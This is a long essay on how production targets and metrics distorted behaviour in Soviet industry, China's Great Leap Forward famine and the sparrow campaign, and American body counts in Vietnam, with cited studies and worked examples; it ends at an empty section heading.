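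Customary knowledge can also serve local power. Craft guilds restricted who could learn their trades, and Scott notes that many masters made apprenticeships longer than the training required, gaining years of cheap labour. In response to the charge that he romanticizes tradition, he says he is claiming only that formal schemes cannot work without some practical knowledge, however unjust the society that produced it. He is glad that washing machines have replaced scrubbing clothes on river stones. He also quotes older sailors of the Bugis, an Indonesian seafaring people, who say that with charts and compasses "anyone can steer". Scott's reply answers the charge but gives planners little help in deciding which customs to keep.

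### How a skill disappears

Bali's farmers could return to coordinated planting because the interruption had been short and the subaks and temples were still there. Many skills exist only in the people who practise them. If one generation stops practising a skill, the next can't learn it by watching, and written instructions leave out whatever the writer never noticed.

In a Malaysian village, Scott saw an elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, rescue a mango tree from red ants. He put dried palm fronds, which curl into tubes, in a place where black ants would lay eggs in them. He then moved the fronds to the tree. The black ants defeated the red ones and left the fruit alone. Villagers remembered the trick from only one or two earlier occasions, so it could easily have died out if families had moved away or bought pesticide.

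Modern industry can lose skills too. In the 1980s American workers made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When the government needed more two decades later, few records remained and almost all the experienced staff had left. New batches failed until scientists discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had not known this, so even thorough notes might have left it out.

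Soviet collective farming lasted so long that most people who had run their own farms before it had died. Soon after 1989, at a congress on reforming Soviet agriculture, most specialists wanted to break up the collectives but despaired over the skills that three generations had lost. A woman from Novosibirsk scolded them, asking how rural people could have survived collectivization without initiative and wits. She had a point, since villagers had kept growing food on their private plots and learned to get around a bad system. But few of them had ever chosen the crops for a whole farm or lived off its profits, and hardly anyone was left to teach them.

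## Soviet factories rewarded for gross output

Soviet factory managers, like the villagers on collective farms, became skilled at getting around a bad system. Their plans specified only part of what customers needed. Economists often use the results, such as steel sheet that was too thick and flats without roofs, to show the effects of a badly chosen target. The target may not be the only cause, though, because Soviet customers usually had nowhere else to buy.

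### How a target reached a factory

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set broad priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for each ministry and region, and ministries divided theirs among factories. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of accounting fraud based on formerly secret archives, explains that industrial quotas were usually in roubles at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were in weight or volume. Many factories also had physical targets, such as tonnes of steel. The main rouble figure was gross output, the value of everything a factory made, including the cost of the materials it had bought. A clothing factory could therefore raise its gross output by using more expensive cloth, without doing any more sewing.

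The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers who had emigrated for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). He found that a director who met the monthly plan usually earned a bonus of 20 to 50% of basic salary, and sometimes as much as 200%. A director who reached 99% of the plan got no bonus. Other managers' bonuses at the factory depended on the same result.

Planners rarely knew how much a factory could make, so they looked at what it had made the year before and asked for more. Suppose a factory with a target of 100 could produce 110. If it did, the director would earn a little extra that year, but the next target might be 110 or higher. One late delivery of coal could then cost everybody the bonus, so it was safer to produce 101. Harrison found 16 fraud cases in which investigators had recorded the manager's false claim. The lowest claim was 100% of the plan and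 the median was 100.9%. These managers could have invented higher figures, although a modest lie was also less likely to attract attention.

Rising targets discouraged new methods too. According to the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, when a factory proposed a technical improvement, planners added the expected saving to its target and penalized the manager if the saving did not appear. Cliff quotes a Soviet complaint that rewarding plan fulfilment "often turns into a method of rewarding technical stagnation".

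### Steel sheet by weight and by area

A hypothetical mill has enough machine time to roll 100,000 square metres of steel sheet a month, and its customers need sheet one millimetre thick. At that thickness, a month's output is 100 cubic metres of steel, which weighs 785 tonnes at 7.85 tonnes per cubic metre.

If planners set a target of 1,200 tonnes, the manager has no time to roll a larger area and can only meet the target by making the sheet thicker. At 785 tonnes per millimetre of thickness, the sheet must be about 1.53 millimetres thick. The mill uses 415 tonnes of extra steel, and its customers get the same area of sheet, about 50% heavier than they wanted.

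Suppose the planners notice this and set a target of 150,000 square metres instead. The mill has time to roll that much, but it still receives only 785 tonnes of steel. Spread over the larger area, the steel is about 0.67 millimetres thick, which is too weak for the customers' purposes. In both cases the manager can truthfully report that the mill has met its target.

Planners could set both figures, 785 tonnes and 100,000 square metres, which would fix the average thickness at one millimetre. But a mill could still meet both targets by mixing sheets that were too thick with others that were too thin. To prevent that, planners would need to know what every customer wanted, and they had neither the time nor the information.

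Soviet mills made their sheet too heavy when their plans were in tonnes, because orders for thin sheet made the targets harder to meet. Transport depots with targets in tonne-kilometres sent lorries on useless journeys. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country from 1953 to 1964, complained about chandeliers made heavy to meet a target in tonnes, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to meet a target in roubles. Output targets also reduced variety, because a factory makes nothing while it changes a machine over to another size or a new design.

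### Paying for one task when quality is hard to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed when an employer should avoid rewarding output, even if it is easy to count. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks. The employer cannot observe this attention directly, but can base pay on possibly inaccurate measurements of the results. A given amount of attention takes the same effort on any task.

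Suppose a worker is responsible for both output and quality, and earns *a* for an extra unit of attention to output and *b* for an extra unit of attention to quality. If *a* is larger than *b*, the worker concentrates entirely on output. An employer who cannot measure quality cannot reward it, so *b* is zero, and even a small piece rate for output draws attention away from quality. With a fixed wage, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the effort as the employer asks. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. If they will, and if the product is useless without some quality, the best contract has no output bonus.

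Holmstrom and Milgrom's central result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

Soviet directors had strong incentives for output and weak ones for nearly everything else, almost the opposite of the arrangement that works best in the model. But directors on fixed salaries might not have kept production up. Stalin's planners, who wanted heavy industry quickly, may also have considered extra tonnage worth some loss of quality.

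### The story of the giant nail

The best-known story about Soviet targets, which may never have happened, is about a nail factory. When its quota is for the number of nails, it makes only tiny ones, and when planners change the quota to weight, it makes only enormous ones. Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, traced the story to a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which they date to 1954. In the cartoon, a worker asks who needs the single giant nail they have made, and the boss replies that this is irrelevant because they have fulfilled the plan.

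In 1957 *Newsweek* reported the story as news, placing the factory in Kuibyshev, a city on the Volga. The manager had supposedly made only small nails, then only large ones, and never medium ones. The passage that the site's users quote does not name the manager or a source. *Newsweek* may have picked up a joke that began with the cartoon, or the cartoonist may have been exaggerating a real case.

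The magazine that published the cartoon reflected the views of the Soviet leadership, according to Russian Life (2021). The cartoon is therefore good evidence that officials in the 1950s knew the problems that targets set by weight could cause and were willing to let readers laugh at the managers, but it isn't evidence of how common those problems were. Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange also found better-documented cases. A factory in Tambov avoided switching to superior chemical equipment because the new models were lighter and its plan was set in tonnes. A shoe factory made 100,000 pairs for young boys because it could get more small shoes out of its allotment of leather, although men's shoes in a range of sizes would have been more useful.

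### Hoarding and false accounts

Soviet managers protected themselves against late supplies and sudden increases in their targets by keeping hidden reserves of materials, machines and workers. They had little reason to economize on equipment, since the state provided it free. Harrison describes a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan using machines it was not supposed to have. Hoarding made sense for a single factory, but it kept parts from other factories that needed them.

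When a factory ran out of reserves, its manager could falsify the accounts. Harrison studied 59 trials from a brief crackdown in 1946–47 and 88 party investigations covering 1943 to 1962. Where the records give a figure, the average fraud covered a shortfall of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. Former Soviet officials had told earlier researchers that false reports were common but usually small. Harrison's cases are consistent with this, because large frauds were more likely to reach the files in Moscow.

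Some managers reported output before they had produced it. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had completed its August plan, but it did not finish until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to complete, but on 2 October it reported completing 100.3% of it. It reached the September target on 15 October. Meanwhile the factory won third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to complain. Harrison thinks their complaints probably exposed the fraud.

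Others delivered unfinished goods. At the end of 1960 Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks, with 50,000 square metres of housing, that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roof. The plan measured housing in square metres, and builders had completed more than half of the year's total in December, as they had in the two previous years. Repairs to the housing added in 1959 cost 11 million roubles, yet the city's executive had shared a bonus of a million roubles for that year's plan.

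The economist Alec Nove suggested in the 1950s that Soviet managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another, so false reports would not greatly distort the growth rate. Harrison's party cases are evidence against this assumption, though there are few of them. They come in three waves, during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the frauds were larger in years when there were more of them. If the waves had simply reflected stricter inspection, the additional cases would have been mostly small.

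### The Ryazan meat campaign

The most notorious fraud began with Khrushchev's promise to catch up with the United States in meat production. In *Scandal in Riazan*, Gorlizki (2013) reconstructs the fraud from party archives. Ryazan was a farming region south-east of Moscow, and its party leader, Alexei Larionov, was a favourite of Khrushchev's. The region delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958, and its quota for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 its party conference pledged 75,000 tonnes. A few days later an official from Moscow asked for 150,000, apparently on Khrushchev's behalf, and Larionov agreed.

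By October 1959 there were not enough cattle left to meet the pledge. Larionov set up a "meat commission", which took animals from farms and households and telephoned district officials before dawn to demand more. When colleagues warned that handing over young cattle would destroy the region's reserves, he answered that they had given their word. The farms were depleting their herds to raise yearly meat output. On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tonnes, and national newspapers celebrated on their front pages.

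Its real production was about 60,000 tonnes. A later inquiry found where most of the rest had come from.

| Meat counted towards Ryazan's pledge for 1959 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| The region's own production | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought in markets, shops and other regions | 39,500 |
| Cattle recorded as delivered but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Meat that existed only on false receipts | 16,800 |

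These figures add up to 147,500 tonnes, very close to the pledge, and Gorlizki thinks the last one is probably too low. The purchases were legal, but they cost 237 million roubles and added nothing to the country's food supply. Leaving cattle on farms was also legal within limits, although officials counted some animals twice and invented others. The false receipts needed much more cooperation. On paper, shops sold meat back to farms, which then delivered it to the state again. The campaign left Ryazan's collective farms with debts of almost 350 million roubles.

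People did report the fraud. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev describing the paper trades and asking where the meat was. The local party secretary collected more than 60 signatures calling the letter a slander, and Evtiukhin backed down. By then Larionov had pledged 200,000 tonnes of meat for 1960. The deception collapsed that summer, and Larionov committed suicide on 22 September, just before he was due to be dismissed. The party expelled five leading officials in the region, but nobody there faced criminal charges.

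Other regions had made similar promises. Kometchikov's *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* examines the campaign for "big meat" in neighbouring Tula. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region, whose leader bullied people at least as much as Larionov did. Kirov reported 97,000 tonnes for 1959 and bought about 37,000 of them, but its false receipts came to less than 1,000 tonnes. Gorlizki argues that Larionov had kept the same loyal district officials for years, so they trusted one another enough to lie together, while Kirov's leader dismissed people so often that few would take the risk.

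Kirov also had a smaller gap to hide in 1959, which could account for some of the difference. But for 1960 it pledged 130,000 tonnes, a pledge later raised to 180,000, and its false receipts in the first half of that year were no more than 895 tonnes. So an impossible target was not enough to produce fraud on Ryazan's scale, although two regions are too few to show that trust was the deciding factor.

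Harrison argues that the lying may have limited the damage. If Larionov had tried to meet the pledge honestly, the region would have slaughtered more of its herds, leaving less meat for later years. But the false success also persuaded other regions to make promises they could not keep. In Ryazan itself, the lying probably did less harm than delivering 150,000 tonnes of real meat would have done, but the harm to the whole country is harder to judge.

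### The 1965 reform and later indicators

Soviet leaders knew that gross output was a poor measure, and in 1965 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, introduced a reform to replace it. Factories would have fewer compulsory targets, and their bonuses would depend on sales and profitability, so they would have to make things customers would accept. They would also pay a charge, averaging 6%, on their buildings and equipment.

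The new measures had their own faults. Officials set prices according to costs, so a product could be profitable even if people did not want it. The new prices also allowed for the charge on capital, so factories had less reason to give up spare machines. Bonuses still depended on meeting a plan, so managers still did best with an easy one. Ministries kept issuing orders on matters that factories were supposed to decide, and by 1970 managers had lost most of their new powers.

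In the 1970s planners tried measuring value added, which excludes the cost of materials. A factory could no longer improve its results by using expensive cloth, but it had a new reason to prefer goods that took a lot of labour. The measure proved unworkable, and planners kept using gross output alongside it.

Targets in roubles also gave factories a reason to raise prices. One furniture factory in Harrison's archives reported its output at provisional prices higher than those later approved. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (2006) treats this kind of hidden inflation as one of a Soviet firm's choices, along with real production and corruption.

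Livestock farming is an especially clear case because the distortion reversed when the target changed. *Soviet Agriculture Under Brezhnev* describes farms slaughtering too many animals when officials wanted record meat sales. When officials then pressed them to rebuild their herds, farms kept old cows alive just to raise the count. These cows ate scarce fodder, and the average milk yield fell sharply.

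Planners also added targets for costs, wages and the range of goods, but each brought new problems. A factory under pressure to cut costs might avoid making a better product, for example, and the more targets there were, the more likely they were to conflict. Removing targets was risky as well, because factories tended to stop making goods that were missing from the plan, such as frying pans or electric irons, and use the capacity for goods that counted toward it.

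### Shortage and captive buyers

The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained poor quality differently. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he argued that socialist firms expected the state to cover their losses, so they kept demanding more materials and investment than the economy could supply. Almost everything was scarce, and buyers had to take what they could get, so a factory could neglect quality whatever indicator it was judged by. Kornai's argument explains why the 1965 reform achieved so little, since a sales target differs little from an output target if buyers cannot refuse the goods.

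But shortage does not explain why the sheet was too thick. A mill with captive customers could sell them bad steel of any thickness, so it had no reason to waste scarce metal unless its target was in tonnes. The old cows are also hard to explain without the headcount. The indicator determined which feature of a product suffered, and shortage meant customers had to accept the result. Each also made the other worse, because heavy sheet used up steel that other factories needed, and a factory short of steel had more reason to cheat or hoard.

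Hungary provides a partial test, because in 1968 it abolished compulsory plan targets for most firms. Shortages continued, as Kornai's theory predicts, and firms kept bargaining with ministries for help. Still, Hungarian shops were better stocked than Soviet ones. Hungary also allowed more private business and imported more consumer goods, so the end of compulsory targets may not have been the main reason.

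Soviet arms factories had output targets too, but military officers stationed at each plant could reject its products. The factories' products were generally much better than civilian goods. This supports Kornai's emphasis on buyers, although the arms factories also had first claim on materials and skilled workers.

In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried something similar in civilian industry, placing inspectors in about 1,500 factories, where they did not answer to the director. The inspectors rejected so many goods that factories missed their plans and workers lost their bonuses. Some workers protested, and the authorities soon relaxed the inspections. Many factories needed better materials and machines to improve their work, and the inspectors couldn't supply them.

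## Falsified harvests and the sparrow campaign in the Great Leap Forward

In Ryazan, false receipts probably saved cattle that farms would otherwise have slaughtered to meet an impossible pledge. At about the same time, false harvest reports in China led the state to take grain that villagers needed to eat, and people died as a result.

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China within a few years. By the end of that year nearly all Chinese farmers belonged to one of about 26,000 communes, which owned the land, stored the grain and fed people in communal kitchens. The state bought grain after the autumn harvest and used it to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. It had banned private trade in grain and stopped people from moving, so a village that ran out of grain could get help only from the state.

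### From pledge to purchase

Local leaders competed to promise and then report record crops. In August 1958 the *People's Daily* announced that a commune in Macheng, in Hubei province, had harvested about 277 tonnes of rice per hectare, roughly a hundred times a normal crop. Farmers there had dug up ripening plants from many fields and packed them into one. In December the government claimed a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. It cut the figure to 250 million the following August, and later official statistics put it at 200 million.

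The false figures also damaged the next harvest. Leaders who thought China had more grain than it could eat moved tens of millions of farm workers to steel furnaces and building sites, and had less grain planted for 1959. That year's harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. State purchases, minus the grain sold back to villages, still rose from about 42 million tonnes to 48 million.

A hypothetical village of 1,000 people shows how the errors combined. It normally grows 300 tonnes of grain and needs 40 of them for seed and animals. The state takes a quarter of the harvest it expects.

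| | Real harvest (tonnes) | Harvest the state expects | State purchase | Left to eat | Calories per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, true report | 300 | 300 | 75 | 185 | 1,820 |
| Normal year, overstated report | 300 | 400 | 100 | 160 | 1,570 |
| Poor year, purchase adjusted | 240 | 240 | 60 | 140 | 1,380 |
| Poor year, purchase unchanged | 240 | 300 | 75 | 125 | 1,230 |
| Poor year, overstated report | 240 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 980 |

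In the last row, the state takes 42% of the crop, but the share in its own records is 25%. In a poor year, the false report leaves each villager with about 400 fewer calories a day than a purchase based on the real harvest would.

### What happened to people who objected

In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "right opportunists" that punished more than three million people. Officials collected that year's grain in October and November, and deaths peaked the following spring. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) judge in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the leadership could have reduced the death toll if it had believed Peng and bought less grain.

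Leaders had some reason to distrust reports of poor harvests. Villages had often understated their crops to keep more grain, and the government had campaigned against the practice for years. A truthful report of a bad harvest therefore looked much like a false one. A purge in 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians who might have told the difference.

In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people in Henan province, officials insisted that peasants were hiding the missing grain and tortured them to find it. They blocked the roads so that nobody could leave, and the post office held back about 12,000 letters, many of them appeals for help. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates in *Tombstone* that at least a million people died there.

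### Estimates of the death toll

In 1981, the demographer Ansley Coale estimated that the famine killed 16.5 million people. Later estimates were higher, with the demographer Judith Banister putting the toll at 30 million in 1987 and the historian Frank Dikötter putting it at 45 million in 2010.

Death toll estimates vary partly because many deaths, especially of infants, never entered the official registers. Coale stayed fairly close to the official death rates, while Banister raised them to fit later censuses and surveys. Dikötter started from an estimate of about 32 million based on local histories and increased it by more than a third because party archives often recorded higher tolls for the same places.

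Researchers must also estimate how many people would have died without the famine. China had about 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds about two million to the estimated famine deaths over three years. Estimates near 30 million seem the most secure because they do not rely on incomplete registers or on scaling up from a limited set of archives.

### Purchases that could not follow the harvest

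Meng and colleagues argue that the famine could have happened even if officials had not lied. The government often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so it based the amount of grain it bought from each place on output from two or more years earlier. If the harvest then fell, the government still bought the same amount.

In their example, region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, and each needs 100 to survive. The state also has to feed a city. It takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B, to share food equally in an average year. If both harvests fall by 20%, A has only 94 tonnes left, while B has 107. People starve in A, which has the better farmland, because the state had counted on a large surplus there.

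Meng and colleagues studied 19 provinces, estimating output from weather, growing conditions, land area and rural population to avoid relying on falsified harvest figures. During the famine, more productive provinces had higher death rates. Provinces that were one standard deviation more productive had death rates about half a standard deviation higher on average. There was no such link in normal years. Records from 511 counties support this result. In the 1990 census, counties with good growing conditions had unusually few survivors among people born around the time of the famine.

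They then compared each province's estimated harvest with the one the government would have expected from past growth. Death rates were close to normal where the harvest matched or beat expectations, and rose as the shortfall grew. From this they calculate that inflexible purchases account for 32 to 43% of the famine's excess deaths. Using reported harvests instead gives a similar estimate of 40 to 43%.

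The sample leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, which other estimates place among the worst-hit provinces. Meng and colleagues also argue that villages as a whole kept plenty of food, about 2,330 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest. They subtract state purchases but apparently not the seed that villages kept. Their figure equals 0.65 kilograms of grain, barely above the level below which Soviet regions suffered famine in 1921–22. The average village probably had less to spare than they suggest, but their case that food was very unevenly distributed remains strong.

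Fixing purchases gave village leaders less to gain by lying, because a village's quota did not depend on its latest report. But it also stopped the government from responding to a true report of a bad harvest.

### Ambitious provincial leaders

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked why some provinces took much more grain than others. They compared provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternates. As Farley (2011) summarizes the reasoning in *Displays of Loyalty*, a full member's next promotion would be to the Politburo, which had about twenty seats, mostly held by veterans of the revolution. An alternate could realistically hope to become a full member, and so had more reason to impress Mao.

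Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee had an excess grain purchase ratio about 3% higher than provinces led by full members, and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They concluded that political rank explained 16.8% of the excess death rate.

These figures are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors serious enough to make its main findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, instead compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in grain purchases near the line was three times the average difference between the two groups. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

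Meng and colleagues tested several signs of political zeal, such as the share of people eating in communal kitchens, and found that they explained much less of the variation in deaths than productivity did. Ambition is still a plausible reason for the false reports, but nobody has reliably measured how many deaths it caused.

### The campaign against sparrows

The Great Leap's planners also tried to protect the harvest from animals. The Four Pests campaign targeted rats, flies and mosquitoes, mainly because they spread disease, and sparrows because they ate grain. Farmers had complained to Mao about the birds. Local governments counted dead sparrows, and newspapers published the totals.

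People killed about two billion sparrows in two years, according to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Teams tore down nests, smashed eggs and killed chicks. Others shot at the birds with slingshots, or banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until they fell from exhaustion. According to one story, the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let the hunters in, so a crowd surrounded it with drums, and after two days the staff needed shovels to clear away the dead birds.

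Sparrows eat a lot of grain, especially in winter, but in spring and summer they also eat insects, which make up as much as 70 to 80% of the diet of their young. Even an accurate count of dead birds would have been a poor proxy for grain saved, because it left out the insects those birds would have eaten.

Biologists had pointed this out before the killing began. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described how Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead anyway. In November 1959, after insect damage had become widespread, the academy's party secretary sent him a report with data on what sparrows ate. In March 1960 Mao ordered the killing to stop, and bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list of pests. He accepted this correction within months, perhaps because dropping one bird from a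 list, unlike Peng's letter, did not call the whole Leap into question.

### How much grain the sparrows might have saved

No one had counted sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues estimated where they had probably been most common. They scored each county's suitability as sparrow habitat using modern birdwatchers' sightings and data on climate and soil. They compared crops in more and less suitable counties before and after 1958. The crop figures covered 421 rice-growing and 495 wheat-growing counties and came from local histories published mostly in the 1990s, when officials had less reason to exaggerate.

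From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Scaled up to the whole country, this amounts to about 27 million tonnes over 1959–61, or 20% of the shortfall in output. The state's share of the crop also rose more in the more suitable counties between 1957 and 1960, possibly because officials expected harvests to improve once the birds were gone. These counties also had higher death rates in 1960. Frank and colleagues attribute nearly two million deaths to the campaign, but doubt that the loss of sparrows would have had this effect without the state's purchases.

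The comparison is clever but has several weaknesses. No systematic records of insect numbers exist, so the data do not directly show that insects caused the losses. Frank and colleagues also name the house sparrow as the dominant species, whereas Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history site, names the Eurasian tree sparrow, which is the common sparrow of Chinese towns and villages. If their sightings were of house sparrows, the scores may describe the wrong bird's habitat. Provinces with higher scores did report killing more sparrows for their size, which is reassuring, though the relationship is loose.

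The timing of the rice losses also raises doubts about the sparrow explanation. Relative to 1957, the more suitable counties were already about as far behind in 1956 as in 1959, so part of the apparent loss may reflect an unusually good 1957. The gap was widest in 1962, two years after the killing stopped. Sparrows may have been slow to return, but hunger could also explain the gap, since the state's share of the crop had risen more in these counties and starving people are less able to farm. Frank and colleagues report that their results survive controls for purchases and other policies of the Leap, but it is hard to remove the effect of hunger completely with such controls.

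The estimate of deaths is weaker than the estimate of crop losses. Over 1958–61, death rates were clearly higher in counties with above-average sparrow habitat, but the estimated link between death rates and the exact habitat score was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Alternative calculations in the appendix imply between about 550,000 and two million deaths, so the headline figure is near the top of the range. The campaign probably did reduce harvests, but the 20% and two million estimates are both quite uncertain.

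### Where the estimates overlap

Two million deaths would be about 12% of the famine's toll by Coale's estimate and 4% by Dikötter's. This share can't simply be added to the 32 to 43% that Meng and colleagues attribute to inflexible purchases, because the two may overlap. If insects destroyed part of a village's crop and the state still took the usual amount, either more sparrows or a smaller purchase might have saved a villager who starved, so both studies could count that death. The overlap is probably greatest where Meng and colleagues use reported harvests, because their main estimates infer the harvest from weather and land and would miss most insect damage. Deaths due to an ambitious leader's excessive purchases could overlap with both.

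Studies of the harvest itself have the same problem. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005) attributed about 33% of the collapse in grain output to moving resources out of farming, and 28% to excessive state grain purchases that left farmers too hungry to work well. Bad weather also contributed, but less than the famine's official name, the "Three Years of Natural Disasters", implies. Crops lost to insects may have caused some of the hunger that Li and Yang measured.

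The state's grain purchases are the most likely main cause of the deaths, because they turned a bad harvest into starvation in particular villages while the state still held grain. The government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, cutting its purchases and importing food. In the process it used up about 30 million tonnes of reserves, enough to give 150 million people 200 kilograms each.

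## Body counts as the measure of progress in Vietnam

American commanders in the Vietnam War received inflated reports of enemy dead, much as Chinese officials had received inflated reports of harvests. The Chinese officials relied on those reports and took grain from villagers who had none to spare. In Vietnam, a unit could raise its count by killing more people as well as by lying.

The United States sent large ground forces to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas in the South. Vietnam had no front line whose movement generals could use to judge progress, as they can in many wars. American troops often fought for a hill or a village, left it and later had to fight for it again. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense and a former president of the Ford Motor Company, believed that managers must check whether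 a plan is working. "Things you can count, you ought to count," he wrote in his memoir, *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995). The memoir lists what his department measured instead of territory, including targets destroyed in the North, traffic on the supply trail, prisoners, captured weapons and enemy dead.

The body count had three faults. Many units reported deaths that had not happened or counted dead civilians as guerrillas. Even an accurate total would have been a poor guide to who was winning. The pressure for kills also encouraged some commanders to fight in ways that killed civilians.

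### The crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, planned to win by attrition. He hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose more people than it could replace by recruiting in the South and sending soldiers from the North.

In a draft memorandum sent to President Lyndon Johnson in November 1966, McNamara calculated how close that point was. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reproduces the memorandum's figures for the previous thirteen months.

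| Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces | Weekly average |
|---|---|
| Killed or disabled by wounds | 1,585 |
| Captured | 175 |
| Defected or deserted | 470 |
| Total losses | 2,230 |
| Replacements | 2,915 |

About a third of these losses were estimates based on assumptions. Analysts multiplied the recorded body count by 1.5 to allow for wounded soldiers who would not fight again, and doubled the number of known defectors to allow for deserters who never turned themselves in.

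Analysts had no count of enemy replacements, so they estimated them by adding the estimated growth in enemy forces, 685 a week, to the losses. If units had invented 500 deaths a week, the estimate of replacements would have been too high by the same amount, and the gap between replacements and losses would still have been 685. Padded body counts therefore could not change whether this calculation showed a crossover. That depended on the estimate of how many enemy soldiers there were.

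The memorandum also included estimates of what more troops would achieve. Allied forces had grown by 166,000, yet weekly enemy losses had risen by only 115. Even on a more generous assumption, another 100,000 troops would add 230 losses a week. The planned force of 470,000 Americans would inflict about 2,450 losses a week, and the enemy could supposedly replace 3,500. At 230 losses per 100,000 troops, closing the gap would have taken roughly 460,000 more troops. McNamara told Johnson that he saw no prospect of reaching the crossover point with either the planned force or a larger one of about 570,000.

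Others read the evidence more hopefully. In a paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume IV, Vietnam, 1966*, Robert Komer, a White House adviser, suspected that enemy losses already exceeded replacements but admitted he could not prove it. By the following spring, Westmoreland believed his forces had reached the crossover point in March. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara (1967) reported that the enemy was losing 1,500 to 2,000 dead a week and that its strength was levelling off at 287,000. Four days later, CIA analysts concluded that the communists' main forces were still growing, and McNamara later accepted that the CIA had been right.

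The argument over enemy strength continued through 1967, when Westmoreland's headquarters removed part-time village militias from its total. Dead militiamen could still be included in the body count, so the change made the crossover look closer than it was. A 1982 CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of deliberately understating enemy strength. McNamara rejected the accusation, and Westmoreland sued CBS but dropped the case in 1985.

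McNamara's memoir acknowledges a deeper problem with attrition. The communists largely controlled their own losses, because they usually chose where, when and how long to fight. If their losses became too heavy, they could avoid battle until they had recovered. American commanders might therefore have been unable to force a crossover even with perfect figures.

### How soldiers counted the dead

After a fight, soldiers searched the ground and reported the number of bodies by radio, and each headquarters added up the reports from the units below it. Under the official rules, the count included males of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried arms. Soldiers could therefore count a dead farmer as an enemy soldier even if nobody had found a weapon. Two units might count the same body, and pilots often had to guess the number of dead from the air. Searching thoroughly could be dangerous,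 and a patrol that guessed high was unlikely to face an inspection.

Officers had a strong reason to guess high. Many commanded a battalion or brigade for only about six months, and superiors could easily compare their kills. Douglas Kinnard, a general who later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel complain that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. According to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), a senior general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." By Goodhart's law, a figure that affected careers so much would become less reliable. Some generals disliked the system. HistoryNet reports that Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer it had seemed ridiculous.

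For *The War Managers* (1977), Kinnard sent 60 questions in September 1974 to 173 fellow army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 64% replied, according to *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2007). Kinnard told *The Washington Post* that 61% of respondents had called the body count grossly exaggerated. That is about 68 generals, or 39% of those he asked, and those who did not reply may have thought better of the count. Criticizing the war was easier by 1974, after American troops had left, but these generals had little to gain by calling the reports false because they had commanded the units that sent them in.

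The total for the whole war may have been more accurate than the individual reports. War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that American estimates were probably off by no more than 15 to 20%, partly because artillery and bombing caused many of the deaths, and officers assessed those more cautiously. Troops also did not count many enemy soldiers who died of wounds or whose comrades carried them away. In 1995 Vietnam's government put its own side's military deaths at 1.1 million, somewhat more than the American count, though its figure covered a longer period.

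But a total can be roughly accurate because invented deaths offset missed ones. Such a total would not help the army judge a particular brigade, which was one of its main uses for the figures. The total could also include many civilians. The historian Guenter Lewy estimated that the reports counted roughly 220,000 civilians as enemy dead, but he reached that figure by assuming that civilians made up a third of the total after other corrections.

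### Operation Speedy Express

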